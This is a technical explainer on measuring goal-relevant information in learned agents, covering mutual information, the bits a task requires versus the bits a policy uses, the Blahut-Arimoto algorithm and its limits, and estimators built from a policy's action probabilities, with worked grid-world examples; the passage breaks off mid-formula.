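# Estimating goal-relevant information in high-dimensional learned agents

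## The quantities: bits a task requires and bits a policy uses

Goal-relevant information is the information about the world that an agent needs to choose actions that serve its goal. The concept belongs to information theory, the mathematics of communication that Claude Shannon founded in 1948. Shannon's theory measures in bits how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. This measure does not depend on meaning, so a bit about the location of food counts the same as a bit about the colour of a wall. Since about 2001, Daniel Polani and other artificial life researchers have narrowed the measure to the bits that affect how well an agent does.

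Biologists are interested in these quantities because nervous systems use energy to process information. The retina of a resting blowfly accounts for about 10% of the insect's energy use, and the human brain for about 20% of a person's, according to estimates in van Dijk, Polani and Nehaniv's *What do You Want to do Today?* (2010). Psychologists use the same mathematics to model how people limit their use of attention and memory, and computer scientists use it to train agents towards simpler behaviour. Researchers can calculate the number of bits exactly in a small simulated world. For an agent that acts on camera images or text through a neural network, they have to estimate or bound it, and they must first decide which of several similar quantities they want.

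### A robot on nine squares

A floor has nine squares, three by three, with a charger in the top right corner. A robot stands on one of the other eight squares, each equally likely, and moves one square up, down, left or right. The state, S, is the condition of the world that matters for what happens next, which here is the square the robot stands on. The action, A, is the move. The reward is 1 if the move brings the robot closer to the charger and 0 otherwise.

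The robot's observation, O, is what it receives through its sensors. The observation can contain more or less information than the state. A camera might show the whole floor and also the wallpaper, while a bumper might register only whether there is a wall directly above. The robot's policy, written p(a|s), gives the probability of each action in each state.

Only "right" earns the reward on the two squares to the left of the charger, and only "up" does on the two squares below it. On the remaining four squares both moves are equally good, so there are many perfect policies. One of them is to go up until there is a wall above and then go right, which requires only the bumper.

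### Entropy, KL divergence and mutual information

Tishby and Polani, in *Information Theory of Decisions and Actions*, set out the standard formulas. Entropy measures uncertainty about a variable before anyone has looked at it:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Averaged over the eight squares, the bumper robot goes up three times in four and right one time in four. These overall frequencies are the action marginal, p(a), and their entropy is

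H(A) = −(¾ log₂ ¾ + ¼ log₂ ¼)
= 0.311 + 0.5 = 0.811 bits.

KL divergence (short for Kullback-Leibler) measures how far one probability distribution p is from another, q. It is the average number of extra bits that someone spends who encodes outcomes as if they followed q when they really follow p:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log₂ [p(x)/q(x)]

It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. For the bumper robot, the distance between what it does on a given square and what it does on average is

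in the top row: 1 × log₂(1 ÷ ¼) = 2 bits
elsewhere: 1 × log₂(1 ÷ ¾) = 0.415 bits.

Going right is rare for this robot, so the squares where it does so stand out more.

Mutual information is the average number of bits that one variable tells about another. For state and action there are two equivalent ways to write it:

I(S;A) = H(A) − H(A|S) = Σ p(s) D(p(a|s)‖p(a))

Here H(A|S) is the uncertainty about the action that remains once the state is known. The right-hand form is the average of the distances just calculated:

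I(S;A) = ¼ × 2 + ¾ × 0.415
= 0.811 bits.

The mutual information equals H(A) because the robot's position determines its action, which makes H(A|S) zero. Mutual information is also symmetric, so someone who watches the robot move once learns, on average, 0.811 bits about where it was standing.

The data processing inequality ties these numbers to the sensors. If X influences Z only through Y, then Z contains no more information about X than Y does, or I(X;Y) ≥ I(X;Z) in the notation of Venkataramanan's lecture *Channel Coding Converse* (2015). Mathematicians use the inequality mainly to prove that something is impossible, according to *Strong data-processing inequalities for channels and Bayesian networks* (2015). In an agent without memory, the state influences the action only through the observation, so I(S;A) can never exceed I(S;O). An agent with memory can also act on what it saw earlier,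 so the observation and the memory together form the middle link. The bumper's signal carries exactly 0.811 bits about the square, and the bumper robot passes on all of it.

### The fewest bits that suffice

How many bits does the charger task require? The definition in general use comes from Polani, Nehaniv and colleagues, in *Relevant Information in Optimized Persistence vs. Progeny Strategies* (2006). They consider every policy that takes only optimal actions and pick the lowest mutual information among them:

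I(S;A\*) = min I(S;A), over all p(a|s) that give probability only to actions optimal in s

A task requires zero bits if the same action is optimal in every state, because the agent can take that action without observing the state. If each state has exactly one optimal action and no two states share it, the task requires H(S) bits, the full entropy of the state.

Without the minimum, the definition can overstate the information a task requires. An earlier version, from 2001, spread probability evenly over the optimal actions in each state instead of searching for the minimum. Polani and colleagues give a two-state example of the problem. In state 1 only action 1 is optimal, and in state 2 actions 1 and 2 are equally good. Under the even spread, the agent always takes action 1 in state 1 and chooses each action half the time in state 2. If the states are equally likely, I(S;A) = 0.811 − 0.5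 = 0.311 bits. But the agent could take action 1 in both states without losing reward, so the task requires 0 bits.

On the nine squares, the perfect policy that uses the fewest bits goes right in the top row, goes up in the right-hand column, and tosses a fair coin between the two on the four free squares. Overall it goes up and right equally often, so the action probabilities on the free squares match the average and those squares contribute 0 bits. Each of the other four contributes 1 bit, which makes the mean 0.5 bits. Mixing any perfect policy half and half with its mirror image cannot raise the mutual information. The mixture goes up and right equally often, so its action entropy is 1 bit, and randomness on the four free squares can subtract at most half a bit from that. Every perfect policy therefore uses at least 0.5 bits.

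The coin-tossing robot therefore uses fewer bits than the bumper robot, even though it needs the better sensor. It has to recognise the squares where a coin toss is harmless, and the bumper cannot distinguish those squares from the right-hand column. I(S;A) measures only how much the action depends on the state, not what the robot has to sense or work out to choose that action.

Requiring strict optimality also makes the bit count insensitive to how much reward is at stake, as Polani and colleagues illustrate with a quiz show. A candidate chooses between two doors, one hiding 100,000 units of prize money and the other nothing, with both arrangements equally likely. The optimal door depends on the arrangement, so the task requires 1 bit. If the worse door instead hides 99,999 units, the task still requires exactly 1 bit because each arrangement still has only one optimal door, even though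 a candidate who always opens the left door wins 99,999.5 units on average. An older measure, Howard's value of information from 1966, does reflect the change. It is the gain in reward from knowing the arrangement, which is 50,000 units in the first quiz and half a unit in the second. However, it is measured in the reward units of the particular task, so it cannot serve as a count of bits.

Polani and colleagues deal with the problem by letting the agent give up some reward. The relaxed definition is

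min over p(a|s) of [ I(S;A) − β · E[U] ]

where E[U] is the expected utility (the reward the agent can expect, including later reward in tasks that take several steps) and β sets how many bits a unit of utility is worth. As β grows without limit, only optimal actions survive and the strict definition returns.

In each quiz, let q be the probability that the candidate opens the better door. The policy uses 1 − H(q) bits, where H(q) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability q. Differentiating shows that the minimum occurs where log₂[q/(1−q)] equals β times the difference between the prizes. If β is 0.001 bits per unit, the product in the first quiz is 100, so q is almost exactly 1 and the policy uses almost the full bit. In the second quiz, the product is 0.001, so q is about 0.5002 and the policy uses less than a ten-millionth of a bit.

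With this change the requirement becomes a curve, with one value for each level of reward, and it can be very steep near the maximum reward. Polani and colleagues computed it for a colony of cells that must grow to 100 cells in order to reproduce. At each step the colony stakes some of its cells on growth, which doubles them with probability 0.4 and otherwise kills them, and the remaining cells shrink by a fixed proportion. When that proportion is one half, the optimal strategy succeeds with probability 0.28 and requires 4.84 bits per decision. A strategy that succeeds with probability 0.27 requires 1.73 bits, and with almost no information the colony still succeeds with probability 0.20. The last percentage point of success therefore accounts for nearly two thirds of the bits the optimal strategy requires, so a required-information figure means little without its reward level.

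### Available, used and required

The available information, I(S;O), is what the sensors provide about the state. The used information, I(S;A), is what a particular policy's actions carry about the state, whether or not every bit helps. The required information is the smallest I(S;A) of any policy that reaches a given reward. For an agent without memory, the used information cannot exceed the available information, by the data processing inequality. A policy that reaches the given reward must use at least the required information, and can easily use more.

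Suppose the wallpaper around the nine squares is red or blue on each trial, with equal probability, and has no effect on anything. A camera robot has to go right in the top row and up in the right-hand column. On the four free squares, it goes up when the wallpaper is red and right when it is blue. It never misses a reward. If the state description (the variables that stand for the state in a measurement) includes both square and wallpaper, the camera makes 3 + 1 = 4 bits available. The description determines the robot's action, and the robot goes up and right equally often, so it uses 1 bit. The task requires 0.5 bits, since the coin-tossing policy ignores the wallpaper and does just as well.

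| Robot | Reward per move | Bits used, S = square | Bits used, S = square and wallpaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bumper | 1 | 0.811 | 0.811 |
| Coin-tossing | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Wallpaper | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

The number of bits a policy uses depends on how one describes the state. If the measurement leaves out the wallpaper, it can't distinguish the wallpaper robot from the coin-tosser.

A policy can use more bits than its task requires even when it doesn't respond to any irrelevant variable. Salge and Polani (2011), in *Digested Information as an Information Theoretic Motivation for Social Interaction*, describe a world with four states in which one optimal strategy takes a different action in each state, which uses 2 bits. Another strategy earns the same payoff by checking only whether the world is in the first two states or the last two, so the task requires only 1 bit.

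People also use more bits than a task requires. Lai and Gershman (2024), in *Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression*, had 200 online participants learn which of three keys to press for each of three images. In one condition, every image had its own correct key, which requires log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. In the other, one key was correct for all three images, and two of the images also had a second correct key. As in the two-state case, this requires zero bits. The participants' I(S;A) was only slightly lower in that condition (a standardised difference of 0.2). They favoured the shared key but did not use it exclusively. Some of the excess may reflect the difficulty of finding the simple policy, since they had to discover by trial and error that the key was shared.

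Robot arms controlled by neural networks show something like the wallpaper effect. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements, on simulated tasks, altering one feature at a time. When they changed only the textures of the table and the surroundings, OpenVLA's success rate fell from 76.5% to 25.3%, and π0's fell from 94.2% to 78.5%. OpenVLA-OFT, a refined version of OpenVLA, fell only from 97.1% to 92.4%. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports a smaller drop for a newer model, from 96.75% on the standard tasks to 94.05% with altered backgrounds.

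Drops in success rate like OpenVLA's are good evidence that background texture affects what the arm does, but they don't measure how many bits the policy uses. A background that never varies in normal operation has zero entropy, so it adds nothing to I(S;A), even if the arm behaves badly when someone changes it. Success rates also miss harmless dependence, as with the wallpaper robot, which would score 100% with either colour.

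The same experiments also showed a policy failing to use available information. When Fei and colleagues blanked out the written instruction, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on one group of tasks. When they instead asked for a different object in the same scene, success fell almost to zero, because the model tended to carry on with the original task. The images had been enough for the original tasks, but the altered tasks required bits from the instruction that the policy did not use.

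### Similar names, different quantities

Three related measures are easy to confuse with these. Van Dijk et al. also define relevant *goal* information, the number of bits an agent must carry, given the state, about which of several possible goals it is pursuing. Tishby and Polani extend the count from a single decision to the whole future sequence of states and actions, and include the information the environment processes as well as the agent's own. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) is less closely related. It shows that an optimal policy contains n log₂ m bits about the world, for n states and m actions, so eight states and four actions give 16 bits. Someone reading the whole policy could use those bits to help identify which of many possible environments it belongs to. They don't measure how much the agent must know about its current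 state to choose its next action.

### What each number takes to obtain

Finding the used bits requires only running one policy and recording what happens. In *Policy Complexity, Reaction Time, and Bounded Rationality in Reinforcement Learning*, Wu and Sims (2026) did this for agents on two small navigation grids, averaging log p(a|s) − log p(a) over the state-action pairs that each trained agent went through in 100 test runs. Such an average weights states by how often the policy visits them, and these frequencies can differ between two policies in the same world. In their formulas, β multiplies the information instead of the reward, so a large β means a simple policy. Finding the available bits also requires only samples, in this case of states and observations.

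Calculating the bits a task requires involves optimising over policies. *Action subsampling supports policy compression in large action spaces* (Liu and Gershman, 2025) gives I(S;A) for a given policy as a sum over states and actions, but finds the best reward for each number of bits by solving for a new policy at every value of β. When states and actions fit in a table, the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm can do this, producing a curve of reward against bits. A caption to such a plot in *Policy complexity suppresses dopamine responses* explains that points above the curve are unachievable and points below it are suboptimal. Samples from one policy give one point on or below the curve, and therefore an upper bound on the bits required for that level of reward. The bumper robot's perfect record proves that the charger task needs at most 0.811 bits, but no amount of further data from that robot would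 reveal that 0.5 bits is enough.

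## Exact calculation with the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm, and where it fails

The number of bits a task requires is a minimum over the infinitely many possible policies, since an action probability can take any value between 0 and 1. The Blahut-Arimoto algorithm finds this minimum by repeating two short calculations. Richard Blahut and Suguru Arimoto published it independently in 1972, and Imre Csiszár later proved that it converges, according to Krishnamachari's tutorial *Finite Block Length Rate-Distortion Theory for the Bernoulli Source with Hamming Distortion* (2026).

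Arimoto used the method to calculate the capacity of a communication channel, which is the most information a noisy line can carry reliably. Blahut also used it to calculate the rate-distortion function in data compression, which is the fewest bits needed to keep the average loss below a given level. For a picture, the loss might be the difference between the original and its compressed copy. For an agent, the state corresponds to the picture, the action corresponds to the copy, and the loss is the reward the agent misses.

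### The two updates

The algorithm minimises I(S;A) − β · E[U] for one value of β at a time. Its inputs are the state probabilities p(s), the reward U(s,a) for every action in every state, and the list of actions. It starts from a guess at the action marginal p(a) and then alternates two updates, which Gottwald and Braun (2018), in *Systems of bounded rational agents with information-theoretic constraints*, write for states and actions as

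1. p(a|s) = p(a) e^(βU(s,a)) / Z(s)
2. p(a) = Σ p(s) p(a|s), summed over the states

Z(s) is the sum of the numerator over all actions, which makes the probabilities in each state add up to 1. The first update takes the agent's overall action frequencies and shifts them, in each state, towards the actions that work well there. The second recalculates the overall frequencies from the new policy. An action with a starting probability of zero would stay at zero, so the initial guess must give every action a nonzero probability. Because the formula uses e instead of 2, β here is scaled for information in nats, the natural-logarithm unit, and 1 nat is 1.443 bits.

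To see why this works, replace the action marginal in the formula for mutual information with an arbitrary distribution q(a):

Σ p(s) D(p(a|s)‖q(a)) = I(S;A) + D(p(a)‖q(a))

The last term is never negative, and it is zero when q is the policy's own action marginal. Minimising over the policy and q together therefore gives the same answer as minimising over the policy alone. The first update gives the best policy for a fixed q, and the second gives the best q for a fixed policy, so neither can make the score worse. The objective is convex in the policy and q together, so the score cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the global one. Gottwald and Braun rely on a 1984 theorem by Csiszár and Gábor Tusnády for the convergence.

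### A run by hand

Suppose a world is in state 1 with probability ¾ and in state 2 with probability ¼. An agent chooses action 1 or action 2, and its reward is 1 if the action's number matches the state's and 0 otherwise. With β = 2, the matching action gets a factor of e² ≈ 7.389 and the other action gets a factor of 1.

Starting from p(a) = ½ for both actions, the first update gives

state 1: p(action 1) = (0.5 × 7.389) ÷ (0.5 × 7.389 + 0.5) = 0.881
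state 2: p(action 1) = 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 7.389) = 0.119

The second update changes the overall probability of action 1 to ¾ × 0.881 + ¼ × 0.119 = 0.690. The next round starts from this value instead of 0.5.

| Round | Action 1 in state 1 | Action 1 in state 2 | Action 1 overall | Success | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.881 | 0.119 | 0.690 | 88.1% | 0.366 |
| 2 | 0.943 | 0.232 | 0.765 | 89.9% | 0.354 |
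| 3 | 0.960 | 0.306 | 0.797 | 89.4% | 0.325 |
| Limit | 0.973 | 0.395 | 0.828 | 88.1% | 0.284 |

The first-round policy and the final policy succeed equally often, but the final one uses 0.08 fewer bits because it chooses action 1 more often in every state. It picks the right action 97% of the time in the common state and only 61% of the time in the rare one.

Krishnamachari derives a closed formula for two-symbol problems of this kind, and it confirms the limit. The minimum number of bits is H(¼) − H(D), where D is the share of mismatches. At β = 2, D is 1 ÷ (1 + e²) = 0.119, and the formula gives 0.811 − 0.527 = 0.284 bits. In Krishnamachari's runs on a source with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, the algorithm typically reached machine precision within 20 to 50 rounds.

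We can also bound a run's error without knowing the true minimum. *Mutual Information Constrained Chernoff Bottleneck* (2026) proves, for a generalised version of the algorithm, that if no action's overall probability grew by more than a fraction ε in the last round, the score is within log(1 + ε) of the minimum. In round 3 the probability of action 1 grew by 4.1%, so the score is at most 0.058 bits too high. The actual error is about 0.004 bits.

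Running the algorithm for many values of β traces the curve of reward against bits. The slope at each point depends on β, as *Lossy communication constrains iterated learning* (2025) explains. In the two-state world, the curve starts at 75% success with zero bits and ends at 100% with 0.811 bits. For any β below 1.10, the best policy is to take action 1 every time. At low β the policy stops depending on the state but can still favor one action, as *Support sufficiency as action-sufficient compression* (2026) notes for the same updates.

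A very large β gives the strict requirement. In the earlier two-state example, only action 1 is optimal in state 1, and both actions are optimal in state 2. Starting from equal probabilities, the first round produces the even spread over optimal actions, which carries 0.311 bits. The overall probability of action 1 then rises from 0.75 to 0.875 to 0.938 and on towards 1, while the information falls towards zero. The second update makes the policy in state 2 depend on what is optimal in state 1, which was not possible under the 2001 definition.

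### Tasks with several steps

In a task with several steps, the value of an action depends on what the agent does afterwards. A shortcut along a cliff is worth taking only if the agent's later steps are precise. A limit on bits makes those steps less precise, which changes the value of the shortcut and therefore the best policy.

Polani and colleagues handled this with a double loop. For the current policy, they calculate the value of each state, V(s), and of each action in it, U(s,a), from a pair of equations known as the Bellman equations:

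V(s) = Σ p(a|s) U(s,a), summed over actions
U(s,a) = Σ p(s′|s,a) [r + V(s′)], summed over next states

Here r is the immediate reward and p(s′|s,a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. They then run the Blahut-Arimoto updates with these values to obtain a new policy, recalculate the values, and repeat until the values of all states together change by less than 0.00001 from one round to the next.

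Their test case was the cell colony, whose 100 states are the sizes from 0 to 99. They treated all sizes as equally likely.

| Share of unstaked cells lost per step | Strategy | Average chance of success | Bits per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | optimal | 0.40 | 3.70 |
| 0.1 | optimal | 0.35 | 5.36 |
| 0.5 | optimal | 0.28 | 4.84 |
| 0.5 | softened (β = 100) | 0.27 | 1.73 |

Knowing the exact size of the colony would take log₂ 100 = 6.64 bits, so even the optimal strategies ignore some information about its size. The strategy has a simple hierarchical pattern when the colony loses no cells, but the colony must distinguish more sizes once there are losses. The softened strategy can be compared only with the 4.84 bits above it, because the other two rows describe different worlds. Polani and colleagues reported that the double loop appeared to reach a unique solution in every example they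 tried, but they had not proved that it always would.

Tishby and Polani joined the two loops into one. They define a quantity F(s,a), which is the information still to come minus β times the reward still to come, and show that it obeys a recursion of the Bellman type:

F(s,a) = E[ log p(s′|s,a)/p̂(s′) + log p(a′|s′)/p(a′) − βr + F(s′,a′) ]

The first term is the information the environment processes in moving to the next state, compared with a fixed guess p̂ about where the agent will be. The second is the information in the agent's next choice. The policy update keeps its old form, with −F in place of βU. They tried the method on a maze in which the agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches the target. With a small β the agent wandered almost at random, and as β grew its route became more direct. In the limit, the method picks a policy that needs the least information among those that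 are equally quick. They assumed known transition probabilities and a uniform p̂. Their calculations converged to a single policy for each finite β, but they too left a proof of convergence to later work.

A harder test showed that the lack of a proof mattered. In *Look-Ahead Relevant Information*, Van Dijk and Polani (2011) ran the 2006 double loop on a grid of 680 cells, which an agent crosses from west to east. Each jump loses the agent 1 point, or 10 if it ends in water. On dry land the agent lands where it aims, and several jumps are usually equally good. On the lily pads half the jumps miss by one cell, so only one jump is optimal in each place and the agent has to keep track of where it is.

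The resulting curve had a dip where policies with more bits scored lower. This cannot happen on a correct curve, because an agent can always ignore extra bits. When van Dijk and Polani sampled policies close to the ones in the dip, some scored better and some worse, which suggests that the loop had stopped at saddle points, which are lowest in some directions and highest in others.

They found a second error, in the bit counts. The 2006 method treats all states as equally likely, although an agent visits some far more than others. For the optimal policy on the grid, the method gave 0.86 bits per step and an average score of −21.12. With that policy's actual visit frequencies, the figures were 1.07 bits and −19. Recalculating the frequencies in every round removed the dip and lowered the bit count at the optimum by 0.03.

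Neither version of the loop accounts for an agent's ability to choose to go where decisions are easy. Van Dijk and Polani therefore adapted Tishby and Polani's recursion to count only the agent's own future bits. The agent took the dry northern path whenever it could and earned the same reward with 0.78 bits per step, a quarter less. At the tightest bit budgets, however, looking ahead did slightly worse than not looking ahead. Van Dijk and Polani conclude that neither method always finds the optimum.

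Tanaka, Sandberg and Skoglund (2017) give the mathematical reason in *Transfer-Entropy-Regularized Markov Decision Processes*. The problem is convex for one decision but generally not for several, because today's action probabilities determine how often tomorrow's states occur, so the objective multiplies unknowns together. They proved that their version of the algorithm, which sweeps forwards and backwards through time, converges to a stationary point, where no small change improves the score to first order. That point can still be a local minimum or a saddle point.

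Only the last decision in a sequence avoids this problem, because no later states depend on it. For that decision, *Information-Theoretic Methods for Planning and Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2016) proves convergence to the global minimum. Gottwald and Braun's extension to chains of decisions also converges, but possibly to a local optimum that depends on the starting guess.

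In *Rollout-Based Approximate Dynamic Programming for MDPs with Information-Theoretic Constraints*, He, Charalambous and Stavrou (2025) recovered convexity by minimising the information subject to a limit on the cost at each step, and by working with beliefs, which are probability distributions over the states given the past actions. The problem is convex for a given belief. But even a few states give a continuum of beliefs, which a direct solution has to divide into a fine grid. To keep the computation manageable, they solve a shorter version of the task in advance and improve the policy while it runs.

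### More states than a table can hold

A state with 30 yes-or-no features has 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion, possible values. With four actions, the policy table has 4.3 billion entries, which take up 34 GB at 8 bytes each. Each additional feature doubles the table, so 40 features need about 35,000 GB.

A program can compute each state's row of the table when needed instead of storing the whole table, because each round needs only the action marginal from the previous one, which here is four numbers. This saves memory but not time, because every round still goes through every state. Another option is to merge states that call for similar actions, as *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026) does with a version of the same updates, but then the answer depends on how the states are merged.

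### Unknown transition probabilities

All the multi-step methods use the transition probabilities p(s′|s,a). The designer of a grid world specifies these probabilities, but nobody has them for a robot arm that pushes a cup across a table, let alone for an agent that exchanges messages with people.

Many agents learn an estimate of U(s,a) from experience, and the updates can use this estimate instead. Errors in the estimate then carry over to the policy, and the exponential magnifies them. If the estimated difference in value between two actions is off by δ, the odds between them in that state are off by a factor of e^(βδ). An error of 0.01 changes the odds by 2% at β = 2 and by a factor of 2.7 at β = 100. Errors therefore distort the policy most near the maximum reward, where β has to be large.

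A value estimate also gives no information about how often a new policy will visit each state. On the lily-pad grid, using the wrong visit frequencies changed the answer from 1.07 bits to 0.86 bits, even though the transition probabilities were known exactly.

### Continuous variables

In its usual form, the algorithm needs discrete states and actions, although *Lossy communication constrains iterated learning* notes that the theory extends beyond them. Applying it to continuous variables such as position, angle or brightness requires dividing each one into cells. With ten cells per variable, the seven joint angles of a robot arm make ten million states, and adding the seven joint speeds makes 100 trillion. *A Survey of Learn-to-Compute Paradigms for Rate-Distortion-Type Problems* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) names this exponential growth as the main reason researchers have turned to neural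 networks for such calculations.

Coarse cells can still provide an upper bound in a task with a single decision. A policy that depends only on the cell is also a valid policy in the original state space, and it uses the same number of bits there. So if the calculation uses the correct average reward in each cell, its result is an upper bound on the bits required for that reward. The bound can be loose, and the cells may rule out high rewards if they group states that call for different actions. In a task with several steps, what happens next can also depend on where in the cell the agent is, so the cells are no longer states in the strict sense.

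Even coarse cells do not make the calculation feasible for camera images. A greyscale picture of 28 × 28 pixels with 256 brightness levels has about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible values.

### A sample instead of the source

Most of those pictures are noise that no camera will ever record. One shortcut is to collect real pictures and treat the collection as the complete list of states, each equally likely. *Neural Estimation of the Rate-Distortion Function With Applications to Operational Source Coding* (Lei, Hassani and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2022) tested this on MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits.

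Their task was compression, not action. For each image the algorithm chooses a reproduction, and the loss is the squared difference between the two, summed over the pixels. The reproductions have to come from a finite list, and they used the same 60,000 images for this list as for the source, so the table has 3.6 billion entries. In theory the result approaches the true rate-distortion function as the number of images grows without limit.

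With 60,000 images, the curve was wrong at both ends. Any image in the collection can be reproduced perfectly by identifying which one it is, which takes log₂ 60,000 = 15.87 bits, so the curve reaches zero loss there and cannot go above that rate. But the source is handwriting in general, which can always produce a digit that is not in the collection. If brightness is continuous, reproducing such a source perfectly takes infinitely many bits.

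At the other end, with zero bits, the best strategy is to reproduce every image as the average of all the images, a grey blur with a mean loss of about 55 on the scale Lei and colleagues used. The algorithm could only use reproductions from the 60,000 images, which do not include the blur, so it used a real digit, with a larger loss.

The curve was also wrong in between. Lei and colleagues compared it with the results of neural image compressors, which show combinations of bits and loss known to be achievable, and the shapes were completely different. The algorithm had solved the problem only for the sample. A larger sample helps very slowly, because doubling the number of images raises the ceiling by one bit. A ceiling of 30 bits would take about a billion images.

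### Running the updates on sampled states

Despite the MNIST result, the algorithm may still be useful for some agents that see images, because the MNIST compression task has 60,000 possible outputs, whereas many agents have only a few actions. A robot with four moves can use at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits per decision, far below the 15.87-bit ceiling for 60,000 sampled states.

The mathematics also becomes much easier. Tanaka and colleagues give the minimum score for a single decision in a form that, with rewards instead of costs, reads

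−Σ p(s) log [ Σ p(a) e^(βU(s,a)) ]

The outer sum is an average over states, and the only unknown in the expression is the best action marginal. One can estimate this average by sampling n states, obtaining the value of all four actions in each, and running the updates with 1/n in place of p(s). The table of values then has 4n entries, however many states the world contains. The result also applies outside the sample, because the first update gives the policy in any new state once its four action values are known.

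In the two-state world, the share of state 2 in a sample of 1,000 states typically differs from ¼ by about 0.014. This shifts the calculated requirement by about 0.02 bits, so the answer would be 0.28 ± 0.02 bits. With 60,000 sampled states, the error falls to about 0.003 bits.

Because the updates fit the action marginal to the sample, the resulting score is slightly too low. Averaging the expression above over new states, with the action marginal held fixed, provides a check. The expression's true value is at least the minimum score for any fixed action marginal, so this average estimates an upper bound on the minimum. Applying the stopping guarantee to one more round of updates on the new states indicates roughly how far above the minimum the bound might be.

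With sampling, a single decision with few actions no longer requires a large table or cutting images into cells, but the updates still need the value of every action. A recording of an agent at work contains the outcome of the action it took, but not the values of the other three. In a simulator, one can return to the same state and try each of them. Elsewhere, one has to trust a learned estimate, and random errors in the estimate can look like relevant information. This makes the method much more reliable for good policies than for perfect ones. Suppose two actions are equally good in every state, so that the task requires zero bits. If the errors vary at random between states, each action will seem better in about half of them, and at very large β the updates give a requirement of a full bit. At β = 2, with estimated differences of 0.01, they give less than a ten-thousandth of a bit.

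A sample of n states can reveal at most log₂ n bits, and this limit matters again when the action set is large, because the task may require more. An agent that writes text chooses among tens of thousands of word fragments at every step, and the number of possible sentences is far larger. An arm with seven joints has a continuum of movements.

Sampling also does not restore convexity in tasks with several steps. Different policies visit different states, so one has to collect new samples as the policy changes. Even then, the updates may stop at a saddle point, as they did on the lily-pad grid. Running the final policy, like running any other, gives only an upper bound on the bits required.

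## Measuring a trained policy from its own action probabilities

A neural network that chooses among a few actions usually calculates a probability for each one before it acts. Anyone who runs the network can read these probabilities for any image, even one the agent will never see again. Mutual information is generally hard to estimate because an investigator has only samples, not the distributions behind them. Here the network outputs p(a|s), so only the action marginal p(a) has to be estimated. For an agent with 18 actions, the marginal is 18 numbers, however many pixels the image has.

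The network gives action probabilities conditional on an observation rather than a state. Conditioning on either gives the same probabilities if a state always produces the same observation, as in a simulator without sensor noise. With noisy sensors, averaging the network's probabilities over the observations that a state can produce gives the action probabilities for that state. Skipping this step gives I(O;A), which is at least as large as I(S;A) by the data processing inequality.

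### From probabilities to bits

Written out in full, the average KL divergence from the policy to the action marginal is

I(S;A) = Σ p(s) Σ p(a|s) log₂ [p(a|s) / p(a)]

To estimate it, one runs the agent, saves the states it visits, calculates the inner sum in each state and takes the mean. The inner sum covers all actions, including those the agent did not take, so the randomness of each draw adds no noise.

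A policy's score, I(S;A) = H(A) − H(A|S), is zero whenever its action probabilities are the same in every state. Garrido-Pérez, Simoens and colleagues (2026), in *Including the Cost of Irreducible Uncertainty in the Policy Compression Framework*, illustrate this with a random policy that spreads its choices over all actions and a constant policy that always takes the same action. The two terms are equal and cancel for the random policy, and both are zero for the constant policy. *Robot Data Curation with Mutual Information Estimators* (2025) uses I(S;A) to judge the quality of robot demonstrations. It needs both terms because selecting for low H(A|S) alone would favour an arm that makes the same movement whatever it sees.

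The result cannot exceed H(A), which is at most log₂ of the number of actions. An Atari joystick has nine positions and a button, so there are 18 actions and the limit is 4.17 bits per decision. Liu and Gershman apply the same limit to people, who often consider only a few of the available actions. Someone who considers four actions can use at most 2 bits, even if hundreds are available.

### Bounds from above and below

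The true marginal p(a) is an average over every state the agent might visit, and a finite run only approximates it. If we instead fix a stand-in q(a) in advance, for example from an earlier run, the policy's KL divergence from q(a), averaged over states, overestimates the used information by D(p(a)‖q(a)). This follows from the identity behind the Blahut-Arimoto updates. *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (Poole, Ozair and colleagues, 2019) traces this upper bound to work by Barber and Agakov from 2003.

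One can also average the policy over the K sampled states themselves, which gives a marginal p̂(a). Applied to the sample, the same identity reads

mean distance to p(a) = mean distance to p̂(a) + D(p̂(a)‖p(a))

Averaged over repeated samples, the left-hand side equals I(S;A), so the mean distance to p̂ underestimates I(S;A) on average by the expected value of the last term. This happens because each state contributes to the average it is compared with, which makes it look more typical than it is.

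Leaving each state out of its own comparison makes the estimate too high on average instead of too low, because the average over the other K − 1 states is independent of that state and so acts like a stand-in fixed in advance. Poole and colleagues use the two estimates to bound the mutual information from below and above without training another network.

For example, suppose an agent meets an obstacle on its left in half of all states and on its right in the other half. It steps right with probability 0.9 in the first case and 0.1 in the second. Overall it steps right half the time, so I(S;A) = 1 − H(0.1) = 0.531 bits. Replacing the overall action probabilities with a stand-in of 0.6 and 0.4 gives 0.560 bits, 0.029 too many.

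Now suppose that a sample of four states happens to include three with the obstacle on the left. The average probability of stepping right is then 0.7, and the lower estimate is H(0.7) − H(0.1) = 0.881 − 0.469 = 0.412 bits. Averaging over all the samples that could occur gives these values:

| States in the sample | Lower estimate, on average | Upper estimate, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.405 | 0.755 |
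| 100 | 0.526 | 0.536 |
| 1,000 | 0.5305 | 0.5315 |

With m actions and K states, the lower estimate falls short by at most about (m − 1)/(2K ln 2) bits when K is large. For 18 actions and 1,000 states, the bound is 0.012 bits.

A single run can still miss the true value by more than this, because unusual states shift both estimates in the same direction. If the distance to the marginal has a standard deviation of 0.5 bits across states, its mean over 1,000 independent states has a standard error of 0.016 bits. Successive game frames are far from independent, so the real error is larger, and many short episodes give a better estimate than one long one.

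### Agents whose probabilities are hidden

Investigators cannot read p(a|s) directly from a person, a mouse, or a commercial model that returns only its choice, so they have to count how often each action follows each state and put these frequencies into the formula. This "plug-in" estimate is too high on average because it includes chance differences as if they were responses to the state. For example, someone who presses four keys at random will still press one key more often for one picture and another key more often for the next.

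For N trials, the excess is approximately

(number of states − 1) × (number of actions − 1) / (2N ln 2)

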